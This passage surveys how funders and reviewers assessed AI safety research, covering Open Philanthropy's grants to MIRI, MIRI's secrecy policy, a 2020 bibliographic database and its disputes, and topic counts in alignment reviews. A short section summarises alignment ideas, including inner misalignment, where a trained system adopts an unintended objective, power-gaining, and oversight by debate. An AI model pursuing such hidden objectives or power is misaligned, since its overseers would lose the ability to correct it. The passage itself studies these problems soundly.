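Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. They thought the reviewed output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

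That comparison annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. One said they would be ecstatic if a bright student who was told to work on AI safety and then left alone came back with anything like these results, but they did not think Open Philanthropy had meant the comparison that way. One reviewer denied that they had been counting papers.

The advisers objected more to the choice of problem than to the quality of the mathematics. One would have preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are. Soares replied that ordinary machine learning researchers were already well placed to do such work. He suspected that the real disagreement was about two questions, which a referee's report on a single paper could not settle. One was how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without understanding in principle how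 it reasons. The other was whether basic research could change the kind of AI that people build first.

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it gave $500,000 for one year. A grant of $1.5 million would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for reasons other than the five results. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did, and had helped other useful people and projects get started. Christiano had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI, which suggested that the others might be missing something. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

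Open Philanthropy also published criticisms of MIRI that a private donor might have kept quiet. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and worried that MIRI's staff had very little practical machine learning experience. MIRI had read the page before publication. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date, with a strong chance of renewal.

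The advisers had conflicts of interest. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and all four did their own research, so they were judging an alternative to approaches they had chosen. Open Philanthropy reduced the problem by using outside reviewers and excluding some work that Christiano might have contributed to. But the outside reviewers assessed only the mathematics, and the doubts about its relevance to AI risk came mainly from the advisers.

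### The review that changed the grant

Open Philanthropy had planned a fuller reassessment after two years, but it acted sooner and in October 2017 granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisations it funded stayed independent.

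Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. It had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a researcher interested in AI safety whom the machine learning community generally regarded as outstanding. Before that, it had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was nearly as excited about MIRI's technical work.

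Open Philanthropy remained sceptical despite its advisers' arguments. It had become more confident only of a weaker claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that can afford many failures can sensibly pay for such a chance. But Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or include the review in its explanation, so donors had to trust its judgement that this one opinion deserved so much weight.

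Dewey had explained earlier in 2017 why he expected little from agent foundations. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a working AI system. Few AI researchers, including those who cared about alignment, strongly advocated the approach. For these two reasons, he estimated a probability of about 20% that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems, if researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He halved this to 10% because he thought a different approach, training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of, would probably leave the theory with little to add.

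Dewey considered an argument against relying on other researchers' lack of interest. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, although few professional philosophers championed it, so its work on AI might also be significant despite having few champions. But a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory thought well of it, and he knew of no similar support for agent foundations among AI researchers. The anonymous review of logical induction later provided some of that support, which helps explain why a single opinion had such an effect.

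Soares replied that Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of success. Bayesian probability has helped engineers understand and justify their methods even though few systems follow it exactly, and he hoped for something similar from a theory of reasoning about mathematics. He compared the danger of weak foundations to an early 1970s choice about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor but was still causing security flaws decades later. Another commenter suspected that Dewey's preferred approach looked more promising only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

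Despite his low estimate, Dewey did not oppose funding MIRI, because hardly anyone else would pay for the work and its researchers had a good record of thinking about AI risk. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the approach was promising, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### Research that outsiders could not read

In November 2018 MIRI made such an evaluation much harder to repeat. Soares's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

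Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples from the history of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, makes the result more trustworthy without making the computer faster, so an AI developer could learn about it without doing harm. Probability theory does not tell anyone how to build a program that recognises cats, but researchers relied on it when they discovered how to build one. Soares thought it very difficult to know in advance which of the two a new alignment idea would resemble.

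Soares had practical reasons too. Some researchers avoided promising lines of thought because they had not worked out whether the results would be safe to share, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares believed few of them benefited, since even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He acknowledged the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

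A donor could not tell how much of the silence was due to each reason, because a dangerous discovery, a half-finished idea and a wasted year would all have looked the same from outside. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who welcomed the experiment because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI said in its own charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

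Larks wrote in that year's review that secret research puts donors in a dilemma. If they fund people who say their work is important and has to be secret, charlatans can take advantage of them, but if they refuse, they reward researchers for revealing results that might be dangerous. Larks agreed that some safety research should stay private but did not see how to judge it, and stopped giving to MIRI.

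In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI told donors about recruitment, events and spending as well as research, but it did not try to prove that its hidden research was good. It had hired three more research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. MIRI still published some work on agent foundations. In its 2018 fundraiser, it directed readers to recent examples but called them "relatively small" compared with two papers it had not yet released. Donors could therefore see that MIRI was active, but the work they could read was probably not representative.

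Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019, three months after the announcement. This was in addition to the 2017 grant, so if both were paid evenly, MIRI received about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped. A committee had taken over the decision, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. Its continued support is understandable because published results had never been its main reason for funding MIRI.

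Other people disagreed about how much the secrecy mattered. One researcher, who was funded by MIRI but made most of their own work public, thought it reasonable to judge alignment organisations only by public output. Another commenter disliked the policy's effects on discussion and recruitment but was not worried that MIRI would abuse it. This person expected that MIRI's staff were still working much as before, but a donor who did not know the staff could hardly judge their character in this way.

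MIRI wrote in 2024 that its main focus from 2017 to 2020 had been a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, and that it was now prioritising policy and communications. A staff member has also mentioned a research push in 2020 and 2021 that "didn't pan out". These later events make Larks's decision look better, but they are only weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy had said from the start that it was paying for a small chance of a large success, and a bet like that usually fails.

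### How two other funds combined opinions

Open Philanthropy's staff discussed the evidence until they could agree on one figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 and advises wealthy donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, instead uses separate estimates from several evaluators. Each evaluator reads the applications and estimates how valuable the first dollar to an organisation would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. The evaluators then discuss the applications and revise their estimates. A program simulates how each evaluator would spend a share of the money, taking account of what the others have already given. The donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

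In a made-up example, Anna and Ben each have $80,000 to allocate between two organisations, X and Y. Anna values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6, and each value falls by 1 for every $10,000 that organisation receives. On her own, she would give X $60,000 and Y $20,000, because another dollar would then be worth 4 at either. Ben thinks X is useless and wants to give everything to Y. As the program spends their money in turn, Ben's dollars lower the value Anna places on further funding for Y, so all of hers go to X. Each organisation ends up with $80,000.

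A committee that required both of them to approve a grant would have given X nothing. The simulation lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund an organisation that everyone else rejects. This suits research like MIRI's, where informed people disagree sharply and the few who like it may understand it best. But one person's mistake can also be expensive, and adding evaluators gives an organisation more chances of finding one who overrates it. Open Philanthropy reached a similar result less formally in 2017, when one reviewer's enthusiasm outweighed several advisers' doubts.

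Many of the people the Long-Term Future Fund supported had no published record for outsiders to examine. The fund's managers publicly explained many of their grants, and the longer explanations covered what the manager knew about the applicant, what the applicant planned to do and what might go wrong. Donors could use these to see how the managers thought and decide whether to trust them with more money. But favourable explanations often relied on conversations or references that donors could not check, and the managers published far less about the applications they turned down.

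### Whether inside access led to different verdicts

Grantmakers could question researchers for days, see unfinished work and ask for referees' reports. They could also see proposals that had not yet been funded, while public reviewers normally see only projects that already have funding. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes how an Open Philanthropy programme officer, with Amodei's help, read the first-round applications to another funder's research competition in 2015. The officer found that the $6 million available would leave a number of promising proposals without money, and Open Philanthropy then planned to add to the sum.

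In MIRI's case, better access led to different verdicts, though not always harsher ones. In 2016 Larks donated on the strength of MIRI's published work. Open Philanthropy paid for expert reviews of some of the same research, found most of it unimpressive, and gave about a third of what it might have. After 2018, only Open Philanthropy kept giving. Neither had much new evidence about the quality of the research. Larks placed more weight on results anyone could inspect, whereas Open Philanthropy cared more about MIRI's history, its values and the chance that a neglected idea might work.

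Access also had limits. Soares later admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the 2016 review. He was surprised by how far apart they still were, since Dewey had a background in alignment research and had worked with MIRI before. One donor who read the evaluation said the remaining dispute was whether MIRI was building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. The donor gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that work might have little value if nobody could explain that value clearly.

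### Why small donors had no evaluator of their own

Small donors would have benefited from investigations like this across the whole field, but the 2016 review shows how much time they would have taken. At Dewey's 100 hours per organisation, covering the 31 in Larks's last review would have required 3,100 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, not counting time spent by referees and the organisations themselves. Much of the work would also have gone out of date within a year or two.

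Lack of expertise was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people clearly qualified to assess MIRI, and could get only one outside reviewer for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Many of the best-qualified people worked for the organisations an evaluator would compare, or for their competitors. An evaluator with access to private documents could have overcome some of these problems, but its readers would then have had to trust it much as they already trusted fund managers, and giving to a fund was easier for someone with a few thousand dollars.

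In a more recent discussion, one commenter complained that several prominent alignment thinkers spent little or no time assessing other people's research. Another replied that detailed reviews take too much effort to produce in large numbers, and are never the deciding factor in which work people do or fund. The second point is usually true, but Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant in 2017 resulted largely from one good review.

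## The 2020 bibliographic database: counting papers and citations

A review like the one Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016 was too expensive to repeat for every organisation. Riedel and Deibel offered donors a cheaper alternative, a list of what each organisation had written and how often other researchers had cited it. They released the database on 22 December 2020 as a library in Zotero, a program for managing references, with spreadsheet copies. They hoped others would build on it, for instance by writing a survey of the field and keeping it up to date.

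Riedel called the database a personal side project, and neither he nor Deibel had technical expertise in alignment. They therefore judged only whether a paper belonged on the list, which was itself difficult, and did not try to judge how important it was.

### Which papers they included

The main requirement was that a paper was directly motivated by concern for the safety of transformative AI and contributed something substantial on the subject. The paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because Riedel wanted to help researchers at institutions where the topic would seem too weird. The two compilers left out work that was merely relevant to safety because there was far too much of it.

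Riedel and Deibel also excluded papers about making AI more capable unless the papers had substantial content on safety. They therefore generally left out articles on driverless cars but included work on the foundations of decision theory. The work also had to be intended for researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* qualified despite its wide release because it contained a lot of research, but a paper that only tried to recruit people to the field did not. Riedel and Deibel did not require peer review, and their standard of quality was low enough to admit anything a preprint server had accepted. They were stricter with blog posts, which had to be reasonably well known among researchers.

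The compilers then divided the papers into two classes. Technical safety covered the design and understanding of AI systems, including agent foundations, and meta safety covered forecasting, governance and strategy. Philosophy could fall into either class. An article on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, counted as technical because it bears on how to design an agent, while an article on how people ought to deploy AI counted as meta safety. The two classes did not separate a MIRI theorem from a DeepMind experiment, and the compilers hoped to add finer categories later.

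### How they found the papers

Riedel and Deibel emailed the 17 safety organisations to ask for lists of their publications, and almost all replied. They took other references from existing surveys, including Larks's reviews and Shah's spreadsheet. They had to classify more than 1,500 papers in total. Software could fetch the bibliographic details of most of these in a click or two, so most of the work was corresponding with authors and deciding how to classify each paper.

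The database links a paper to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged funding from it. In a few cases, the link relies on the organisation's own account of how much it had supported the author.

The compilers aimed for near-complete coverage only of work in traditional formats that safety organisations had produced since 2016, and they collected about 360 such items. They also collected about 570 items from earlier years, other institutions and the web, without claiming completeness. These included 358 web items, of which 106 came from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. Riedel described the way they had chosen the web items as "pretty random". The Alignment Forum reported about 2,000 posts the following year, so the database held only a small part of what researchers had written there.

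Riedel and Deibel based nearly all their analysis on the 360 items. This was sensible, because a count from the other collection would have depended heavily on which surveys they happened to read.

### Sharing out the credit

Many papers had links to several organisations. Counting a joint paper once per organisation would have inflated the totals, so the compilers used fractional counts. If a paper was linked to *n* safety organisations and had *c* citations, each organisation received 1/*n* of a paper and *c*/*n* citations.

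Here is an invented example with two safety organisations, A and B:

| | Citations | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by A alone | 60 | 1 paper, 60 citations | none |
| Paper by A and B | 40 | ½ paper, 20 citations | ½ paper, 20 citations |
| Paper by B and a university group | 200 | none | 1 paper, 200 citations |
| Total | 300 | 1½ papers, 80 citations | 1½ papers, 220 citations |

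The totals add up to three papers and 300 citations, so nothing is counted twice. But the equal division is arbitrary. An organisation that contributed one of ten authors gets as much credit as one that contributed the other nine, and a funder can get as much as an employer. The university group in the last row gets nothing because it is not one of the 17 safety organisations, so B gets credit for the whole paper. B would look productive if its staff often joined projects that other people led.

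CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI produced the most technical safety research in traditional formats. Citations were spread much more unevenly than papers, so Riedel and Deibel replotted part of the citation chart at a larger scale to make the smaller totals visible. They called the drawbacks of measuring research this way "massive". They thought citations measured, at best, how much people had discussed a paper, and were a poor guide to its importance for much the same reasons that the most discussed subjects on Twitter are not the most important ones.

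The citation totals also favour borderline work. A paper on interpreting neural networks can interest thousands of researchers who have never thought about transformative AI, while a paper on agent foundations may interest a few dozen. The compilers therefore suggested that readers start at the top of the most-cited lists and skip anything not sufficiently devoted to safety. Because the citation figures had no dates attached, the compilers could not correct for the advantage of older papers by, say, comparing citations from each paper's first two years.

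The compilers calculated the share of each organisation's papers that it had written with each of the others, to show who worked with whom. The same collaboration can produce very different percentages for the two partners. If a small organisation wrote four papers, two of them with a company that wrote 40, the joint papers make up 50% of the small organisation's output and 5% of the company's. The calculation covered only joint work among the 17 organisations, so one whose staff wrote mainly with outside academics would have appeared to work alone.

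Even a careful count of papers meant little for some organisations. The compilers included only the featured articles from AI Impacts' blog and wiki. BERI did not require the researchers it supported to acknowledge it. The total for AI Safety Camp, which let people try out research early in their careers, included papers from a related programme for more experienced participants. MIRI kept most of its results private, so its only 2020 entries apart from some blog posts were papers that had already been available as preprints for several years. The numbers were more useful for university groups that published in the usual way, but a donor would still have needed each group's budget, which the database did not include.

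### The missing papers of 2020

The number of technical papers appeared to fall between 2019 and 2020, which surprised the compilers. The apparent fall was much smaller across all organisations than among the safety organisations alone. The last row below is the difference between the other two.

| Technical papers in traditional formats | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 92 | 82 | −10 |
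| Safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Everyone else | 19 | 32 | +13 |

The fall affected many organisations, including the four largest contributors, so it was not mainly caused by MIRI's secrecy, which in any case began in 2018. Meta safety showed no such fall. Riedel and Deibel listed several possible reasons and found none of them convincing.

One possible explanation was that the compilers had not yet found all the 2020 papers. An organisation can't report a paper until its staff mention it, and a survey can't cite work that appeared after it. The compilers thought this effect might be large. But it should have hidden meta safety papers too, and the number of meta safety conference papers rose. Late reporting could explain the difference only if the technical groups were slower to report. There is a little support for this: Riedel remarked that small organisations were more likely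 than large ones to answer his emails, and two of the four main technical contributors were large companies. However, papers from outside the safety organisations were the hardest to find, and their number also rose.

The dating rule makes the fall more puzzling. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance, but redated it to the year of publication once a journal or conference had published it. The latest year's count therefore included older work as well as new preprints, which should have inflated the total.

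The pandemic doesn't easily explain the missing technical papers. Most of them were conference papers, but the pandemic disrupted conferences for everybody, and meta safety researchers still published more conference papers than the year before. Technical researchers outside the safety organisations also produced more. The pandemic may have been harder on large experimental teams than on people who write alone, but nothing in the database shows this.

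Researchers may have been posting work online instead of publishing papers. The compilers reported that with web content the figures were 125 for 2019 and 161 for 2020, but it is slightly unclear whether these are totals or web items alone. If they are totals for all organisations, web items rose from 33 to 79. If they are web items alone, the rise was 36. Either increase is larger than the fall in papers. The rise in meta safety conference papers is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the Alignment Forum was mainly for technical researchers, who had more reason to move there. But the compilers may have noticed a larger share of recent posts than of older ones, and posts are smaller pieces of work than papers.

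The last explanation is that the research had moved to other institutions. If a researcher left CHAI for an ordinary university department and continued the same work, the safety organisations' total would fall and the outside total would rise. The outside total did rise, from 19 to 32, and those 13 papers would account for more than half of the 23 missing ones. This explanation also fits the meta safety figures, since there is no reason to expect that people in governance changed jobs at the same time. But it depends on the part of the database that the compilers trusted least, and they did not show that any particular group of researchers had moved.

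The fall from 73 to 50 may also be partly due to chance. If papers appeared independently at a steady rate, the difference between two such yearly totals would have a standard deviation of roughly 11 (the square root of 73 + 50), so a fall of 23, about two standard deviations, would be unusual but not extraordinary. Papers tend to come in batches, around conference deadlines and large projects, so the totals probably vary more than this. For all organisations together, the fall of 10 is less than one standard deviation. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the field as a whole produced less technical research in 2020.

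The unexplained fall made Riedel and Deibel lose confidence in the data, so they decided not to show how each organisation's output had changed over time. Those trends might have been more useful to a donor than a five-year total, since they could have shown which organisations were becoming more productive.

### Steinhardt's objection

On the day the database came out, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, said he was glad to have it but thought it favoured large organisations such as DeepMind and CHAI.

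Steinhardt pointed to two papers by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, both dated 2019. The database included *AugMix*, on training image classifiers to cope with unfamiliar data, but not an earlier paper that tested classifiers on blurred, noisy and other corrupted images. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought this bias was especially unfair to doctoral students. He said Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan would have been at or near the top of the citation lists in most years if the database had covered all their safety-relevant work, though he acknowledged that he was not impartial about them.

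Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations of any size. He and Deibel could ask an organisation for a list of its work but had no easy way to track researchers outside these organisations, and he agreed that this was unfair. Steinhardt suggested following citations from known papers and looking at authors' personal web pages. Riedel and Deibel had tried both, but found too few new papers per hour, and they lacked the expertise to decide which citations were worth following.

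The dispute had been about finding papers, but it became harder to resolve when it turned to neural-network verification, which tries to prove that a network will behave correctly on a whole range of inputs. A photograph of a cat has far too many slightly altered versions to test one by one. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method calculates a region that is certain to contain every output the allowed alterations could produce. If the whole region corresponds to the answer "cat", no such alteration can change the network's answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues instead added random noise to many copies of an image and used the network's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, small alterations to the image almost certainly can't change the result.

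The database contained a verification paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and another co-author, but neither of these. Riedel added both, along with the missing paper by Hendrycks, but guessed he would remove them at the next annual review because their motivation was too near-term. He thought Hendrycks's papers would have appeared even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

Steinhardt answered that by this test about half of DeepMind's papers in the database should be removed too, since they were on almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to Wong's work. He believed that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers would fail because others would probably have produced similar papers within three years, but he thought it unreasonable to demand that research be so hard to replace. He also suspected that anyone trying to judge a paper by its motivation would end up relying on the organisation's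 name.

Riedel conceded that the criterion could favour certain organisations, and said that he would drop most of those DeepMind papers as well. But he explained that by "motivation" he meant whatever made the topic stand out from the others the authors might have studied, rather than their altruism. In particular, he meant whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI.

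This test differs from the one in the published criteria, and the two can give opposite results for papers on verification. The topic might be unusually promising for safety, which would favour including the papers. But many researchers would have studied it anyway for the sake of present-day systems, which would exclude them. Riedel had used the second test against Hendrycks's papers and then defended the first.

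Steinhardt expected that if a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and few academics had noticed, the database would reliably have included the group's papers. In reality, many academics worked on verification, largely because early papers by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and her co-authors had shown them promising ways to do it. He thought this was a strictly better outcome, yet it counted against including the papers. He proposed including early work that had opened up a productive line of research, such as the first papers on adversarial examples.

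Riedel accepted that he might well have included the imaginary MIRI papers, because MIRI would have explained their connection to transformative AI in the text, making it easier for him to see. He added that such an explanation might also have tricked a non-expert like him into seeing a stronger connection than there was. He thought the MIRI papers should have been excluded too. When he found such an inconsistency, he would lean heavily towards excluding everything, since he had no time for anything else.

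He thought an ideal database would include notable early work. But "as a layman", he could not tell from the abstracts of the verification papers that they were notable. Citation counts would not have settled this, because he needed to know whether safety researchers in particular were citing a paper. He could have asked experts about one or two papers but not about hundreds, and he appealed for researchers willing to judge batches.

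Steinhardt's argument about consistency was the stronger one, and Riedel hardly disputed it. For donors, this means that DeepMind's totals, and perhaps OpenAI's, include work that the database would have left out if an unaffiliated student had written it. Strict exclusion would have treated the student and the company equally, but it would also have removed research that Steinhardt and others considered valuable for safety. Under either policy, the count would have missed some research that might help.

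### A search site and a test for language models

Larks thanked the compilers for pointing out relevant papers. The spreadsheet was large enough to be awkward to browse, and Ozzie Gooen's *AI Safety Papers*, a website built in a few weeks for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, made it searchable. Readers could click on an author or organisation to see more of their work, and the site displayed the Alignment Newsletter's summary and opinion of a paper if there was one. It listed forum posts and academic papers together. Gooen suggested that it might later combine citations with karma, or become the basis for a formal review system.

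One researcher who tried the site quickly found his own manuscript and liked the newsletter summaries, because Google Scholar rarely leads to commentary on a paper. But he found nothing useful on his current research topic, and a well-known OpenAI post on the growth of computing power was missing. Gooen had used the site to gauge how promising a researcher or institution seemed, which was close to the database's original purpose.

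The data on the site dated from December 2020. Riedel and Deibel had hoped to update the database every several months, but they seem never to have released a second edition. A reader later asked for papers from the past couple of years, without success. Riedel had expected to remove the verification papers at the annual review, which may never have happened.

The compilers' decisions were later reused to test language models. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) tests whether language models can do 11 classification tasks of the kind people give to research assistants. Riedel was a co-author, and one task was to decide whether a paper belonged in his database. The model received the inclusion criteria almost word for word, with 50 labelled examples, and had to label 1,639 other items.

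The scores are F1 scores. For each label, F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of papers given that label that deserved it, with recall (*R*), the share of papers deserving the label that received it:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Alex and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the two labels, and a perfect result would be 1.

| Method | Score on the AI safety task |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with labelled examples | 0.656 |
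| GPT-2, with labelled examples | 0.612 |
| Crowd workers | 0.609 |
| GPT-Neo, with labelled examples | 0.605 |
| AdaBoost, a method based on counting words and phrases | 0.556 |
| GPT-3, with instructions only | 0.362 |
| The same label every time | 0.344 |

The score in the last row implies that the two labels were almost equally common, with about 52% of the papers in the larger class. GPT-3's 0.656 therefore means that it labeled roughly two papers in three correctly, while random guessing would get half right. This was one of only three tasks on which GPT-3 beat the crowd workers, but the workers labeled a sample of just 100 papers, with five votes on each, so their score could easily be off by more than the gap between it and GPT-3's.

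Alex and colleagues attributed the crowd workers' difficulty to their lack of expertise in AI safety. This probably contributed, since Riedel had struggled for the same reason. But some of the labels were also questionable. One published example that the database labeled *TAI (transformative AI) safety research* is a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom on how often natural catastrophes destroy planets. Its abstract discusses black holes and the stability of the vacuum but not AI, so a careful reader who followed the instructions would have excluded it and been marked wrong.

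The test also has some bearing on Steinhardt's complaint. The examples listed authors and places of publication but not the authors' employers. If an organisation's name had influenced the compilers' decisions, a labeller would have had trouble reproducing those decisions because the name was not in the data. The low scores are consistent with this, but equally consistent with vague criteria, mistaken labels or weak models.

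Alex and colleagues expected that models would need substantial advances to beat the crowd workers across all the tasks. About eight months later, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported that a model called T-Few averaged 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the crowd workers and 62.7% for GPT-3. Those averages cover all 11 tasks, which include classifying customers' questions to a bank and detecting hate speech, so they do not show whether T-Few was any better at recognising safety research.

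Later compilers nevertheless gave the job to language models. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of papers that its creator built with Anthropic's model before looking for a way to add LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts. By 2026 another group had used a model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019. Classifying every paper meant that the group didn't need to email organisations, and that doctoral students had the same chance of inclusion as DeepMind's staff. The group also counted adversarial robustness papers as safety research, although Riedel would have excluded most of them, and found that robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

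## Where research effort went, by topic and by institution

Robustness ranked high in that count partly because machine learning conferences accept many papers on it and the group classified them all. Larks's last review, from the same three years, has 110 tagged entries, only one of them tagged "Robustness". Both counts can be right, since one covered conferences and the other mostly covered organisations a donor might support. But they give very different pictures of what people worried about AI safety were doing, so it matters how the entries in each were chosen.

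### Shah's headings for 2019

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018. He thought he had about 500 articles to choose from, and he linked to more than 300. The summary has 14 headings.

Shah began with arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. The traditional argument is that a powerful system will avoid inconsistent choices that others could exploit. Certain theorems imply that such a system acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and a system that pursues one goal this hard is dangerous. Critics replied that the theorems prove too little, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can be chosen afterwards. Shah agreed that the case for expecting goal-directed systems rests on intuition and conceptual argument, though he found these quite strong. Under the same heading, he described Comprehensive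 AI Services, a proposal in which many specialised systems do the work people had imagined a single agent doing. Some of these systems would do AI research, so progress could still speed itself up.

The second heading, on agency and optimisation, was mostly about mesa-optimisers. Researchers had divided the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means training a system on an objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means making sure the system adopts that objective rather than another that happened to produce good behaviour in training. They had trouble defining an optimiser, because a definition based only on what an object does might count a bottle cap as one, since it keeps water in the bottle.

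Work on value learning had a similar difficulty. To infer people's values from their behaviour, a machine has to separate those values from people's mistakes, and it cannot do so from the behaviour alone. Shah reported some grounds for optimism, such as designing machines to stay uncertain about people's goals and keep learning from people.

Under robustness, he included the finding that adversarial examples exploit real statistical patterns, which hold in new data but break when someone alters the input slightly. He thought it was too much to ask that a system never fail, since people make mistakes too, so he narrowed the problem to building one that always tries to do what its users want. One form of this is corrigibility, which means trying to keep people in control.

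Overseers may eventually have to judge systems more capable than themselves. Besides Christiano's iterated amplification, Shah described debate, in which a system argues against a copy of itself and a human judge picks the winner. Both methods try to approximate the answer an enormous group of people would reach by dividing up a question. Researchers disagreed about whether such a group could do every task that matters, because many thought some problems need a lot of context and a flash of insight.

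The other headings were narrower. Work on impact regularisation tried to stop a system from having large side effects, for example by penalising it for gaining power. Work on oracles dealt with predictions that come true because people believe them. One remedy was to have the system predict what would happen if its prediction had no influence. Forecasters argued about whether AI would advance smoothly enough for people to notice problems and fix them in time. Decision theory got one sentence, in which Shah said he had not followed it very much.

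The review is a good guide to the ideas people were discussing, but much weaker evidence of how much work went into each. Shah ordered the topics to show connections between them and warned that the order did not reflect their importance. He also left out or only briefly linked to papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure, because he could say little about them beyond the score. That probably removed more machine learning experiments than essays. He named no authors or organisations in the text because he wanted readers to judge the arguments on their merits. This makes the review nearly useless for comparing institutions.

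### Tags in the last Larks review

The table below is a rough count based on the topic tags in Larks's 2021 review. Every paragraph with a tag counts once, even if it covers two papers or a whole series. The count includes pieces by grantmakers and by people outside the listed organisations.

| Tag | Entries | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 18 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (6) |
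| Strategy | 15 | Centre for the Governance of AI (4) |
| Forecasting | 13 | AI Impacts (4) |
| Overview | 10 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (4) |
| Interpretability | 7 | CHAI and the Alignment Research Center (2 each) |
| Value learning | 6 | CHAI (4) |
| Game theory | 6 | Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group (4) |
| Ethics | 6 | Global Priorities Institute (3) |
| Agent foundations | 5 | People outside the listed organisations (2) |
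| Near-term issues | 5 | People outside the listed organisations (2) |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour) | 3 | CHAI (2) |
| Capabilities | 3 | OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought (1 each) |
| Ten other tags | 13 | |
| Total | 110 | |

Policy, strategy and forecasting make up 46 of the 110 entries (42%). The technical safety tags (interpretability, value learning, game theory, agent foundations, inverse reinforcement learning, and three with one entry each) make up 30 (27%). This is surprising because the reviewer was sceptical about policy and thought many strategy papers added little.

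The first group's share seems to be large mainly because Larks covered only a sample of CHAI's papers and could not read most of MIRI's work, while smaller groups that wrote about governance got full coverage. The Washington think tank's 14 entries matter less, since the share would still be 40% without them. Technical research was probably a larger part of the field than of the count, which covers only what a donor could read about in the review.

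The tags are also loose, and Larks called them unscientific. One of the five agent foundations papers, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI, has little to do with MIRI's programme. In its model, people care about *N* things but tell a machine about only *M* of them. Because resources are limited, the machine gets more of the *M* things by sacrificing the other *N* − *M*. Someone else could reasonably have tagged the paper as value learning.

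Tag counts can miss a whole topic in this way. In 2021 several researchers were working on how to get AI systems to tell the truth. Owain Evans and colleagues proposed standards of truthfulness for AI, and Larks tagged their paper as strategy. Larks put a set of test questions on common misconceptions, from Evans's institute, under "Other", and tagged two posts by Christiano, about training a system to give honest answers instead of persuasive ones, as interpretability. These four entries, as many as CHAI had on value learning, were spread across three tags, so a count by tag would show no work on honesty.

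### Sorting articles by computer

One way to avoid such decisions is to let software group the articles. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues did this for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a project at AI Safety Camp. They collected alignment writing from many sources and analysed the two largest non-overlapping ones, the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv, which together supplied 2,845 articles.

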